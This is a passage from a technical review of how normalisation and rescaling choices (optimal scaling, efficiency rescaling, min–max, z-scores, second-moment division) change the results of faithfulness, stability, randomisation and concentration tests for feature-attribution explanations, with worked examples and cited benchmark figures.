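Yeh and colleagues mention in an appendix that they applied "optimal scaling" to each attribution before calculating infidelity, to make the comparison fair. They give no formula, but Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, do. Write $p$ for the predicted change and $d$ for the actual change. Multiplying all scores by $c$ gives an infidelity of

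$$c^2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[pd] + \mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

This is a parabola in $c$, and its lowest point is at

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[pd]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}.$$

Optimal scaling multiplies the scores by $\beta$. Gevaert and colleagues take the averages over perturbations of a single input, so each attribution gets its own $\beta$ for each prediction.

Suppose the only perturbation removes all features. The predicted change is then the sum of the scores, $s$, and the actual change is the output difference, $\Delta$. The infidelity is $(s-\Delta)^2$, the square of the efficiency gap, so efficiency means zero infidelity for this one perturbation. The optimal factor is

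$$\beta = \frac{s\Delta}{s^2} = \frac{\Delta}{s},$$

which is exactly the factor in multiplicative rescaling. Multiplicative rescaling is therefore optimal scaling for a test that only ever removes everything.

Such a test cannot compare methods after scaling, because with one perturbation and one adjustable factor, any attribution whose scores don't sum to zero gets a perfect result, even one that gives all the credit to a null feature. The same problem can arise with a noisy baseline, one of the perturbations that Yeh et al. and Gevaert et al. both use. It moves all features to the baseline plus random noise, so with very little noise all the perturbations are almost the same.

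With more varied perturbations, the optimal factor $\beta$ generally differs from $\Delta/s$. Multiplicative rescaling before the test then does not change optimally scaled infidelity, because $\beta$ cancels it, but additive rescaling can still change the result.

### A reversal in the running example

Suppose we test the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$, by removing $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, and both together. Each removal sets the product $x_1x_2$ to zero, so the output drops by 1. The occlusion scores (1, 1, 2, 0) predict drops of 1, 1 and 2, and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0) predict drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

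The next table shows the infidelity for these three removals and for all seven ways of removing one or more of the first three features.

| Scores | Three removals | Three removals, optimally scaled | Seven removals | Seven removals, optimally scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw occlusion | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.286 | 0.169 |
| Occlusion after multiplicative rescaling | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.169 |
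| Occlusion after additive rescaling | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| Shapley values | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 0.095 |

For the three removals, Shapley values predict the output changes better than raw occlusion scores do. If the tester first rescales the occlusion scores to sum to the output difference, occlusion predicts the changes better. The Shapley values stay the same because they already sum to that difference. With optimal scaling, the two methods perform equally well.

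The tie occurs because each method gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal scores, so the methods differ only in scale on these removals. If both scores are $c$, the infidelity is $2c^2 - \tfrac{8}{3}c + 1$, which is lowest at $c = 2/3$. Raw occlusion has $c = 1$ and the Shapley values have $c = 0.5$. Rescaling lowers the occlusion score to 0.75, which is closer to 2/3 than either of those values.

This improvement is partly luck, because the rescaling factor depends on $x_3$, which the test never removes. In the model $x_1x_2 + kx_3$, multiplicative rescaling gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of $(1+k)/(2+k)$. Rescaled occlusion does better than the Shapley values if $k$ is between 0 and 4, but worse if $k$ is larger.

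The seven removals include $x_3$, and multiplicative rescaling wrongly lowers its score from 2 to 1.5. On these removals, Shapley values beat multiplicatively rescaled occlusion, with or without optimal scaling. Additive rescaling lowers the score of $x_3$ only to 1.75, and additively rescaled occlusion ties with Shapley values unless the tester also applies optimal scaling.

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests of faithfulness "rank-non-equivalent" if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Raw and optimally scaled infidelity fit this definition. For example, multiplying the Shapley values by 10 raises their raw infidelity over the seven removals to about 305, far worse than the 0.286 for occlusion. With optimal scaling, the enlarged Shapley values still score better than occlusion, at 0.095 compared with 0.169. A study that reports "infidelity" should therefore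 state which version it used.

### What optimal scaling hides

The formula allows $\beta$ to be negative. If every occlusion score has the wrong sign, the scores are (−1, −1, −2, 0), and their raw infidelity over the three removals is 5.67. Optimal scaling multiplies them by −2/3 and reduces the infidelity to 0.111, the same as for the correct signs. A heatmap of the unscaled scores would still show evidence for the prediction as evidence against it.

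A simple remedy is to allow only factors of zero or more. The best factor for the reversed scores is then zero, which gives an infidelity of 1, the same as an attribution of all zeros. Reporting $\beta$ along with the infidelity would also reveal the error.

Using a separate factor for each prediction also hides whether a method's scale varies between predictions. Suppose removing a feature lowers the output by 1 in two predictions, but a method scores it 2 in one and 0.5 in the other. Separate factors of 0.5 and 2 make both scores exact. With one shared factor, the best choice is 0.59, which leaves an average infidelity of 0.26. Anyone who plans to average scores over a dataset therefore needs the shared factor.

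Optimally scaled infidelity also differs from the correlation tests because predicting the average change correctly improves an attribution's score. Correlation subtracts the average from both the predicted and the actual changes. In the three-removal example, the output always drops by 1, so the correlation is undefined, but infidelity can still be computed. If real perturbations all lower the output by similar amounts, an attribution can have low infidelity without predicting which perturbations have larger effects.

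### How published comparisons use it

Optimal scaling is necessary when a method's scores have an arbitrary size. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) test PullbackAscent, which changes an image in a few steps to make the chosen class more likely. Each pixel's score is its total change. Larger steps generally produce larger scores, so without this scaling, infidelity would partly depend on the user's choice of step size.

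PullbackAscent had an average infidelity of 5.4 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 29.5 for the same procedure with ordinary gradients and 66.8 for integrated gradients. Each attribution was multiplied by its optimal scaling factor, so scale alone cannot explain these differences.

Another pair of methods in the same experiment was ranked in opposite orders by infidelity and faithfulness correlation. FusionGrad averages gradients over random changes to both the image and the network's weights. Replacing its gradients with the ones Satkiewicz and colleagues propose improved infidelity from 58.5 to 10.1 but worsened the faithfulness correlation from 0.344 to 0.306. The two tests' different treatment of the average change may explain this, but they also used different perturbations.

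Yeh and colleagues tested whether infidelity agrees with how useful explanations are to people. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on its caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from explanations whether a classifier used the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
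| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Scores chosen to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, but only the last explanation clearly beat guessing. That explanation also had an advantage because the perturbations used to define infidelity removed either the left or the right half of the image, which separated the picture from the caption. The result therefore supports infidelity as a measure when the perturbations match the question people want to answer.

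Satkiewicz and colleagues calculated infidelity with Quantus, a library of tests for explanations, and state that they applied optimal scaling. Users can check how any library scales scores by calculating the average infidelity over several predictions, doubling the scores for one prediction, and recalculating the average with the same random perturbations. If the average stays the same, the library fits a separate factor to each prediction. If it changes, users can double the scores for all the predictions instead. The library fits one shared factor if the average then matches the original, and does no scaling if it doesn't.

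### Rebuilding a model's predictions from explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests how well an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs on new data. It reports results both for scores as given and for scores with fitted coefficients.

To turn SHAP or LIME scores into a predictor, they sort training examples into 20 groups by each feature's value, one feature at a time. They average the feature's scores in each group and connect the averages with straight lines to form a curve. For a new input, they read each feature's score off its curve, add up the scores and add a constant. They then compare the total with the model's output.

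Two other methods produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction as one feature varies, while accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in a feature. The experiment covered 13 real datasets and four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The results are average $R^2$ values, where 1 means perfect agreement with the model and 0 means no better than always predicting the model's average output.

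| Explanation | Scores as given | Fitted coefficients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.025 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.093 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.103 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.222 |

Fitting the coefficients reduced SHAP's lead over LIME from 0.258 to 0.061 but didn't change the order of the methods. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that LIME's scores contain useful information but have the wrong scale, because ridge regression shrinks them. Reporting only one of the two columns would mislead readers about LIME.

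However, the fitted version multiplies each feature's curve by its own coefficient, which can change the proportions between features. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would have closed if every curve had been rescaled by the same factor.

Some of the gain also comes from correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, with independent features and enough data, fitting coefficients to PDP curves cannot improve the result. On artificial data with independent features, the relative gain was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model types, and slightly negative for random forests. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, the gain ranged from 4% for random forests to 59% for neural networks. PDP has no ridge penalty to shrink its curves, yet it gained 0.103 on the real data. Shrinkage may therefore account for only part of LIME's gain of 0.222.

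The scale of the scores also affects how badly a wrong explanation performs. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values on each curve, SHAP's $R^2$ fell to −0.416, but LIME's fell only to −0.218. LIME's scores are smaller, so even when they are wrong, the outputs they predict stay close to the model's average output. When none of the methods explains the model well, a test without rescaling can therefore favour methods that give small scores.

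The sign problem occurs in practice in LIME's software. In regression mode, it stores its coefficients twice, once with the signs reversed, and the copy a user would naturally choose is the wrong one. Selbæk and Hammer noticed this mistake during development and note that it turns a positive result into a negative one. Fitted coefficients would have hidden the mistake, because reversing all their signs exactly undoes it.

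They also warn against a simpler way of turning SHAP scores into a predictor, which sums the scores for each training example and predicts a new output as an average of these sums, weighted toward nearby examples. Efficiency fixes each sum, so the individual scores don't affect the prediction. Invented scores with the same sums would predict equally well, and the test would measure only how similar the model's outputs are at nearby points.

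### Infidelity and shuffled explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then evaluated the tests themselves by damaging explanations, either adding noise to the curves or shuffling the curve values, and counting how often each test ranked the original above the damaged version. Random guessing would be right half the time. The noise levels are multiples of each curve's standard deviation.

| Test | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
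|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictor | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |

Infidelity detected noisy explanations fairly well but gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two times out of three. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling assigns the scores to the wrong feature values without changing their sizes, and that infidelity mainly tests size. The rebuilt predictor had an advantage in this experiment because it makes its predictions from the curves that were damaged.

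The perturbations may also have contributed. The infidelity test added small random amounts to the features, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on standardised data. For small, independent perturbations with variance $\sigma^2$, the actual change is approximately $I^{\top}\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient, so infidelity is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,\|\phi - \nabla f\|^2.$$

The test therefore measures how close the scores are to the gradient, but SHAP scores are not gradients. For $f = 2x$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is always 2, while the SHAP score is 2 at $x = 1$ and −2 at $x = -1$. If the tester doesn't divide these scores by the feature's value minus the baseline, the correct score at $x = -1$ looks badly wrong. Swapping the two scores gives the same average infidelity, so the test can't distinguish the correct explanation from the swapped one.

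This mismatch could bring infidelity down to chance level, but on its own it does not explain a result below 50%. Optimal scaling cannot correct the scores when several features lie on different sides of their baselines, because it applies one common factor and the conversion needs a different factor for each feature.

The experiment also illustrates the problem of output units. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four methods separately for each model and data split, infidelity and the rebuilt predictor had an average rank correlation of 0.433. When they pooled all datasets and models, the correlation fell to 0.120, probably because infidelity, unlike $R^2$, depends on the size of the output changes, which differs between datasets.

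### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Some tests use the relative sizes of the scores but ignore their overall scale. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, extend the insertion test in this way. Their method, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), restores features in order of absolute score and tracks two curves. The model response, $M_k$, is the class probability after the first $k$ features, adjusted so that it rises from 0 to 1. The density response, $D_k$, is the share of the total absolute score that those $k$ features hold:

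$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_i|}.$$

The insertion result is the average model response minus a penalty for the distance between the curves:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} M_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N}|M_k - D_k|.$$

A high result requires both a good order and suitable proportions. For example, if the first feature restores two thirds of the output, it should hold two thirds of the total score. The deletion version adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, because lower values are better there. Walker and colleagues also recommend reporting the insertion result minus the deletion result, so that a method cannot look good by doing well on only one test.

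In the running example, restoring $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ in turn takes the output from 0 to 2, 2, 3 and 3. Dividing by 3 gives a model response of 0, 0.67, 0.67, 1 and 1. The results below leave out the final clipping and normalisation.

| Scores | Average model response | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, raw or after multiplicative rescaling | 0.833 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| Occlusion after additive rescaling | 0.833 | 0.071 | 0.762 |
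| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.042 | 0.792 |

An ordinary insertion test would give all these attributions the same score. The Shapley values score best on MAS because $x_3$ holds two thirds of their total, which matches the effect of restoring it first. Multiplicative rescaling does not change the result, but additive rescaling makes it worse here. Because MAS uses absolute values, reversing every sign in an attribution does not change its score.

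Walker and colleagues give an example in which the penalty changes which method scores better. They explain a model's output for a photograph of a warplane with guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, and with left integrated gradients, which uses only the early part of the path from the baseline.

| Method | Average model response | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
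| Left integrated gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

Left integrated gradients ordered the pixels slightly better but spread more of its total score over the background. Walker and colleagues regard these background scores as noise and count the reversal as a success for MAS. But the model response was already close to its maximum after a small fraction of the pixels, so the penalty favours any method that concentrates its scores on those pixels. If other parts of the image contain redundant evidence, an accurate attribution might give them substantial scores and therefore lose the comparison.

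### Distance to known true values

When the correct scores are known, a tester can directly measure how far a method's scores are from them and doesn't need a common total. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) do this in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* for networks that produce a separate linear model for each input. The network outputs an intercept and one weight per feature. Each feature's attribution is its weight times its value, and the attributions plus the intercept always equal the prediction.

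Contributions can have the correct total even when the weights are wrong. In an example by Hammer and colleagues, the true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is (2, 4), so the features contribute 2 and 12. The network can produce weights of 7 and 0, which give contributions of 14 and 0. The total is still 14, so multiplicative and additive rescaling change nothing, but infidelity reveals the error. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 1, whereas a weight of 7 implies a drop of 7. Lowering $x_2$ from 4 to 2 lowers the output by 6, whereas a weight of 0 implies no change.

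Hammer and colleagues therefore add a form of infidelity to the training loss. This term measures how well the weights for one input predict the network's output at points between that input and similar training examples. They then compare the weights with the true local effects, the slopes of the function that generated the data.

| Quantity | True value | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
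|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared prediction error | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Both networks predicted almost equally well, but only the one with the penalty had accurate weights. The other network's weights are far too small, and multiplying them by a common factor helps little because they also have the wrong proportions and one has the wrong sign. Even the best factor, about 50, turns them into −0.23 and 0.45, which lowers the squared distance to the true effects only from 1.25 to 1.01.

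To choose the strength of the penalty, Hammer and colleagues rescale the infidelity itself instead of the scores. If $F_0$ is the infidelity of the network without the penalty and $F$ is the infidelity with it, they calculate

$$\frac{F_0}{F + F_0}.$$

The result is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 if the penalty makes no difference. Values of 0.98 to 0.99 were typical in their experiments, and 0.98 means the penalty reduced infidelity by a factor of 49. Changing the units of the output doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies $F$ and $F_0$ by the same number. Weights that are too large or too small still increase $F$, whereas optimal scaling would hide such errors.

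## Comparisons of heatmaps with one another: stability, randomisation and concentration

A stability test compares the attributions for two similar inputs, a randomisation test compares those for a trained and an untrained model, and a concentration test measures how a single attribution spreads its scores over the features. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and lists continuity and parsimony among the qualities that such tests measure. These tests do not check whether the scores predict the model's output, and the output does not fix a scale for the scores, so the tester has to choose one.

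### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|.$$

In practice, testers estimate max-sensitivity by adding random noise to the input several times and taking the largest change in the scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 also multiplies max-sensitivity by 10, so a method can appear more stable just because its scores are on a smaller scale. Suppose method A's scores move from (10, 20) to (11, 20), and method B's from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2). The changes are 1 and 0.1, so B looks ten times more stable, although its first score doubled while A's rose by only 10%.

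Dividing the change by the length of the original attribution gives 0.04 for A and 0.45 for B. *Playing the Network Backward* uses this relative version on 200 test images, with 50 noisy copies of each. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, still defines max-sensitivity in the absolute form. Bhatt and colleagues do not prescribe a distance measure, so a tester could also use the angle between the two attributions, which does not depend on their lengths.

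The relative version has a weakness too, since adding a constant to every score can lower it. Adding 10 to all of B's scores leaves the change at 0.1 but greatly increases the attribution's norm, so the relative max-sensitivity falls from 0.45 to 0.007.

Absolute max-sensitivity can also overstate the benefit of smoothing. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs from 0.93 to 0.48. Averaging makes scores steadier, but it can also make them smaller. If a map were pure noise, averaging 100 independent copies would cut both its size and its absolute max-sensitivity to a tenth. The relative value would stay near 1.4 ($\sqrt 2$), which is typical of two unrelated maps of equal length.

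Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero. An efficient method can't do this, because its scores have to change whenever the output difference does. But the most stable efficient method gives every feature an equal share of the output difference, which is no more informative than constant scores.

### Instability from efficiency rescaling

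Multiplicative rescaling uses a different factor at each input. If the raw scores change by $\delta$ and the factor changes from $c$ to $c'$, the rescaled scores change by

$$c'\delta + (c'-c)\,\phi.$$

The second term can be large even when the raw scores barely change. For example, if $k$ stays at 2 in the earlier model $x_1x_2 - kx_3$ and the input $x_3$ rises from 0.95 to 1.05, the scores are the same as they were for $k = 1.9$ and $k = 2.1$. The output difference changes only from −0.9 to −1.1, but the raw sum crosses zero, so the factor jumps from −9 to 11.

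| Scores | $x_3 = 0.95$ | $x_3 = 1.05$ | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw occlusion | (1, 1, −1.9) | (1, 1, −2.1) | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Multiplicative | (−9, −9, 17.1) | (11, 11, −23.1) | 49.2 | 2.3 |
| Additive | (0.67, 0.67, −2.23) | (0.67, 0.67, −2.43) | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, −1.9) | (0.5, 0.5, −2.1) | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The relative version of the test still shows the instability, because the two rescaled attributions point in nearly opposite directions. Someone who rescales before testing would therefore mistake instability created by the rescaling for instability in occlusion.

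Additive rescaling is much safer here. If the output difference changes by $d_\Delta$ and the raw sum by $d_s$, additive rescaling changes the squared distance between the two attributions by $(d_\Delta^2 - d_s^2)/n$, so it makes a method less stable only if the output difference changes more than the raw sum.

### The parameter-randomisation test

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. Their measures included Spearman correlation, with and without absolute values, and SSIM, which scores how similar two images look.

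Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the model's weights were randomised, so the method failed the test. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The maps still looked like the original image, and their absolute values stayed correlated with those of the original maps, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later found the same drop for integrated gradients in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. When Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50, the correlation for integrated gradients was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

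In a note about an earlier version of the test, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) trace the apparent failure of integrated gradients to taking absolute values and to including pixels that score zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero. When absolute values are taken, these pixels share the bottom of both rankings and push the correlation towards 1. If the signs are kept, they rank between the positive and negative scores and have much less influence.

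Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation of the absolute scores to about 0.4. Some correlation remained because integrated gradients multiplies both sets of gradients by the same pixel values. Sundararajan and Taly checked this by multiplying digits by random vectors, which gave an average correlation of 0.424. When the signs were kept, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

The display scaling also hid a change in the sum of the scores. As the network became more random, its score for the original label fell, and the sum of the integrated-gradients scores approached zero. The pictures couldn't show this because stretching each map so that its lowest score becomes black and its highest becomes white makes a faint map look as strong as any other. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scaling to the range from −1 to 1 hides the sum, but they argue that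 this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. They may be right about perception, but the scaling still removes evidence that the attribution responded to the model.

Sundararajan and Taly limit their reply to integrated gradients on handwritten digits, and they don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

### How efficiency rescaling can fake a pass

A randomised model has a different output from the trained model, so rescaling each map to its own model's output difference also changes the map's size. Suppose a method ignores the weights and returns (2, 1, 1) for both models. If the output difference is 8 for the trained model and 0.08 for the random one, multiplicative rescaling gives (4, 2, 2) and (0.04, 0.02, 0.02). The distance between the rescaled maps is large, although the original maps were identical.

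The method would still fail under rank correlation, since both maps have the same order. But if the random model's output difference is −0.08, the second map becomes (−0.04, −0.02, −0.02) and the correlation is −1. If the output difference is positive for some images and negative for others, the average correlation could be near zero, and the method would appear to pass.

### Dividing by the root of the second moment

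Any test that measures a distance between maps needs a common size. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, divide each score by the root of the map's second moment:

$$\frac{\phi_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi_j^2}}.$$

Dividing the scores by their root mean square makes the average squared score 1. This is similar to dividing by the standard deviation, but it uses distance from zero rather than from the mean. Binder and colleagues prefer zero because it means "no contribution" in these methods, whereas the mean score has no particular meaning.

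They argue against dividing by the largest absolute score because a single pixel then sets the scale. For example, if one pixel in a map of 50,176 scores 10 and the rest score 1, raising that pixel to 20 lowers the other scores from 0.1 to 0.05 when they are divided by the maximum, but only by about 0.3% when they are divided by the root of the second moment. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of pixels. Among normally distributed scores, the largest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50,000 about 4.2.

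After this normalization, the mean squared difference between two maps is

$$2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Identical maps give 0, unrelated maps 2 and opposite maps 4. A higher value counts as better in the randomisation test, and gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2.

Random noise also scores 2, since two noise maps are unrelated. The normalization removes differences in size but cannot distinguish a method that responds to the weights from one that is merely noisy. Binder and colleagues prove that favouring low SSIM or low rank correlation rewards noise in the same way. Efficiency rescaling can still distort the comparison, because a negative factor changes the useless method's result from 0 to 4.

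Good explanations may also change only partly when layers are randomised. Skip connections carry activations around the randomised layers, and in a ResNet-34 the logits before and after randomising some layers were clearly correlated. Strong activations below the randomised layers also tend to stay influential. If the activations in one group are at least ten times larger than those in another group with the same number of activations, the probability that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

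Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation scored worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on an occlusion test. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, found a similar trade-off in a climate model: integrated gradients, gradient-times-input and relevance propagation were more faithful than plain gradients but scored worse on randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

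### Entropy and the Gini coefficient

Concentration measures start from each feature's share of the total absolute score, $p_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$. Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is low when a few features hold most of the total. The Gini coefficient is high in that case. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i (2i-n-1)\,a_i}{n\sum_i a_i}.$$

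Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the shares unchanged, so neither measure changes. Adding a constant changes both. For the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$:

| Scores | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, raw or after multiplicative rescaling | 1.04 | 0.375 |
| Occlusion after additive rescaling | 1.20 | 0.321 |
| Shapley values | 0.87 | 0.500 |

Additive rescaling makes the occlusion scores look less concentrated, partly because the null feature now has a score of −0.25.

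Resolution also affects measures of concentration. Enlarging a 7-by-7 map to 224 by 224 pixels by repeating each cell 1,024 times adds about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,024, to the entropy. It leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, but a coarse map may already have been more concentrated because it cannot record fine detail.

### Absolute values and min–max scaling

Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the scores run from 0 to 1. Many image studies take absolute values first. The next table shows the results with and without absolute values for two attributions, the first of which includes a null feature.

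| Scores | Sum | Signed min–max | Sum | Absolute value, then min–max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.33) | 1.83 | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | 1.75 |
| (4, −2, 1, −1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.17) | 1.67 | (1, 0.33, 0, 0) | 1.33 |

Signed min–max scaling gives the null feature a third of the top score and sets the feature that scored −2 to zero. Taking absolute values first makes that feature the second most important. In the second row, scaling the absolute values also sets two features that affect the output to zero. Neither version preserves the sum of the scores.

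In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) apply absolute values and min–max scaling to every map in a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight vision networks and 1,000 images, so that the tests measure where the scores lie and not how large they are. This suits tests of whether the highest scores fall on the object, but it is poorly suited to faithfulness correlation. A score of −2 means that removing the feature should raise the output, but its absolute value implies that the output should fall.

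In the benchmark, every method's average faithfulness correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$). Possible reasons are the lost signs and the small number of perturbations, 20 per image.

In the concentration test, LIME had Gini coefficients of 0.76 to 0.90 and RISE had 0.02 to 0.04. RISE scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible, so even a pixel that has no effect on the output gets a positive score. Min–max scaling should remove most of this constant, which all pixels share. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.33, so values near 0.03 suggest that the constant was still present when the coefficients were calculated. Nishankar and colleagues warn against reading the concentration results as a quality ranking, because LIME and Grad-CAM produce coarser maps than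 the gradient methods.

Their stability results also show that extreme values can distort an average. In a separate check of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 100 images and a standard vision transformer, the median max-sensitivity was 2.0 but the mean was 18.1, and one image reached 523.

### Averaging the maps of several methods

When methods disagree, some researchers average their maps. Without normalization, the method with the largest scores dominates the average. For example, the average of (300, 100, 200) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) has the same order as the first map, and the second has almost no effect.

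*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) combines seven methods on a ResNet-18. PolyCAM, which builds its scores from the network's activations, dominated the raw average. Min–max scaling reduced the effect, but maps with many high values, such as those from Grad-CAM and RISE, still influenced the average more.

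They compared four normalizations on 2,000 images:

- Min–max scaling gave the best insertion result.
- Dividing by the sum of absolute scores, or by the map's length, gave the best deletion result.
- Z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, came close to the best on both tests, and Mahlau and Nolde recommend them.

Averaging the maps after z-score normalisation gave an insertion score of 0.381, better than any single method. Subtracting half the standard deviation between the methods at each pixel, which penalises disagreement, raised the score to 0.390. This penalty makes sense only after normalisation, because otherwise it would mostly measure differences in units.

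Efficiency rescaling is a poor way to give attributions equal influence on an average. If efficient attributions all have the same total, their average is also efficient, but those with larger positive and negative scores can still dominate it. For example, (0.6, 0.4) and (50, −49) both sum to 1, but their average is (25.3, −24.3), which mostly reflects the second attribution.

### Normalization in Quantus and how the options compare

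Quantus offers three main normalization functions. The first divides scores by the largest absolute score, and the second divides them by the square root of their second moment, as Binder and colleagues propose. The third divides positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. For the scores (4, −2, 1, 0), the results are (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0), (1.75, −0.87, 0.44, 0) and (1, −1, 0.25, 0), respectively. The third function makes the negative feature look as strong as the top positive one. Quantus has a separate setting for taking absolute values, so a study should report both this setting and the normalization function.

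Some tests need scores in a fixed range. *AttributionLab* measures recall, roughly how much of the known correct area the scores cover. Larger scores raise recall, so the study normalizes them to between −1 and 1 to keep recall from exceeding 1.

| Normalization | Purpose | What it loses | Tests it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative efficiency rescaling | Scores as parts of the output difference | Linearity; signs if the factor is negative; stability if the raw sum is near zero | Predicting the effect of removing all features |
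| Additive efficiency rescaling | Correct total with the smallest change to the scores | Zeros and ratios | Distance to an efficient reference, such as Shapley values |
| Dividing by length or root second moment | Equal overall size | Total and units | Stability, randomisation, averaging |
| Dividing by the largest absolute score | Fixed range with signs | Total and units; one pixel sets the scale | Display, recall |
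| Scaling each sign separately | Full range for both signs | Balance between positive and negative scores | Locating positive and negative features separately |
| Z-scores | Equal mean and spread | Zeros, signs and total | Averaging before an order-based test |
| Min–max, with or without absolute values | Full colour range | Signs and total; zeros can move | Display; finding the highest-scoring pixels |

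The order matters if a study combines efficiency rescaling with one of the normalizations in the last five rows. Each of these normalizations cancels any earlier multiplication by a positive factor, so multiplicative rescaling beforehand has no effect unless its factor is negative. Z-scores and signed min–max scaling also cancel additive rescaling. Dividing by the length, the second moment or the largest score does not, so the constant from additive rescaling remains in the scores being tested.

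## Whether scores should have to sum to the output

Efficiency rescaling makes sense only if the scores ought to sum to the output difference. Researchers disagree about whether they should, and most of their arguments concern unrescaled scores.

### The case for a fixed total

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that efficiency is the only axiom an attribution needs, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain. The paper splits a game-based method into two choices. The value function $v(S)$ defines the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the allocation turns these values into one score per feature. Shapley's axioms govern only the allocation, and no allocation can correct for a badly chosen value function.

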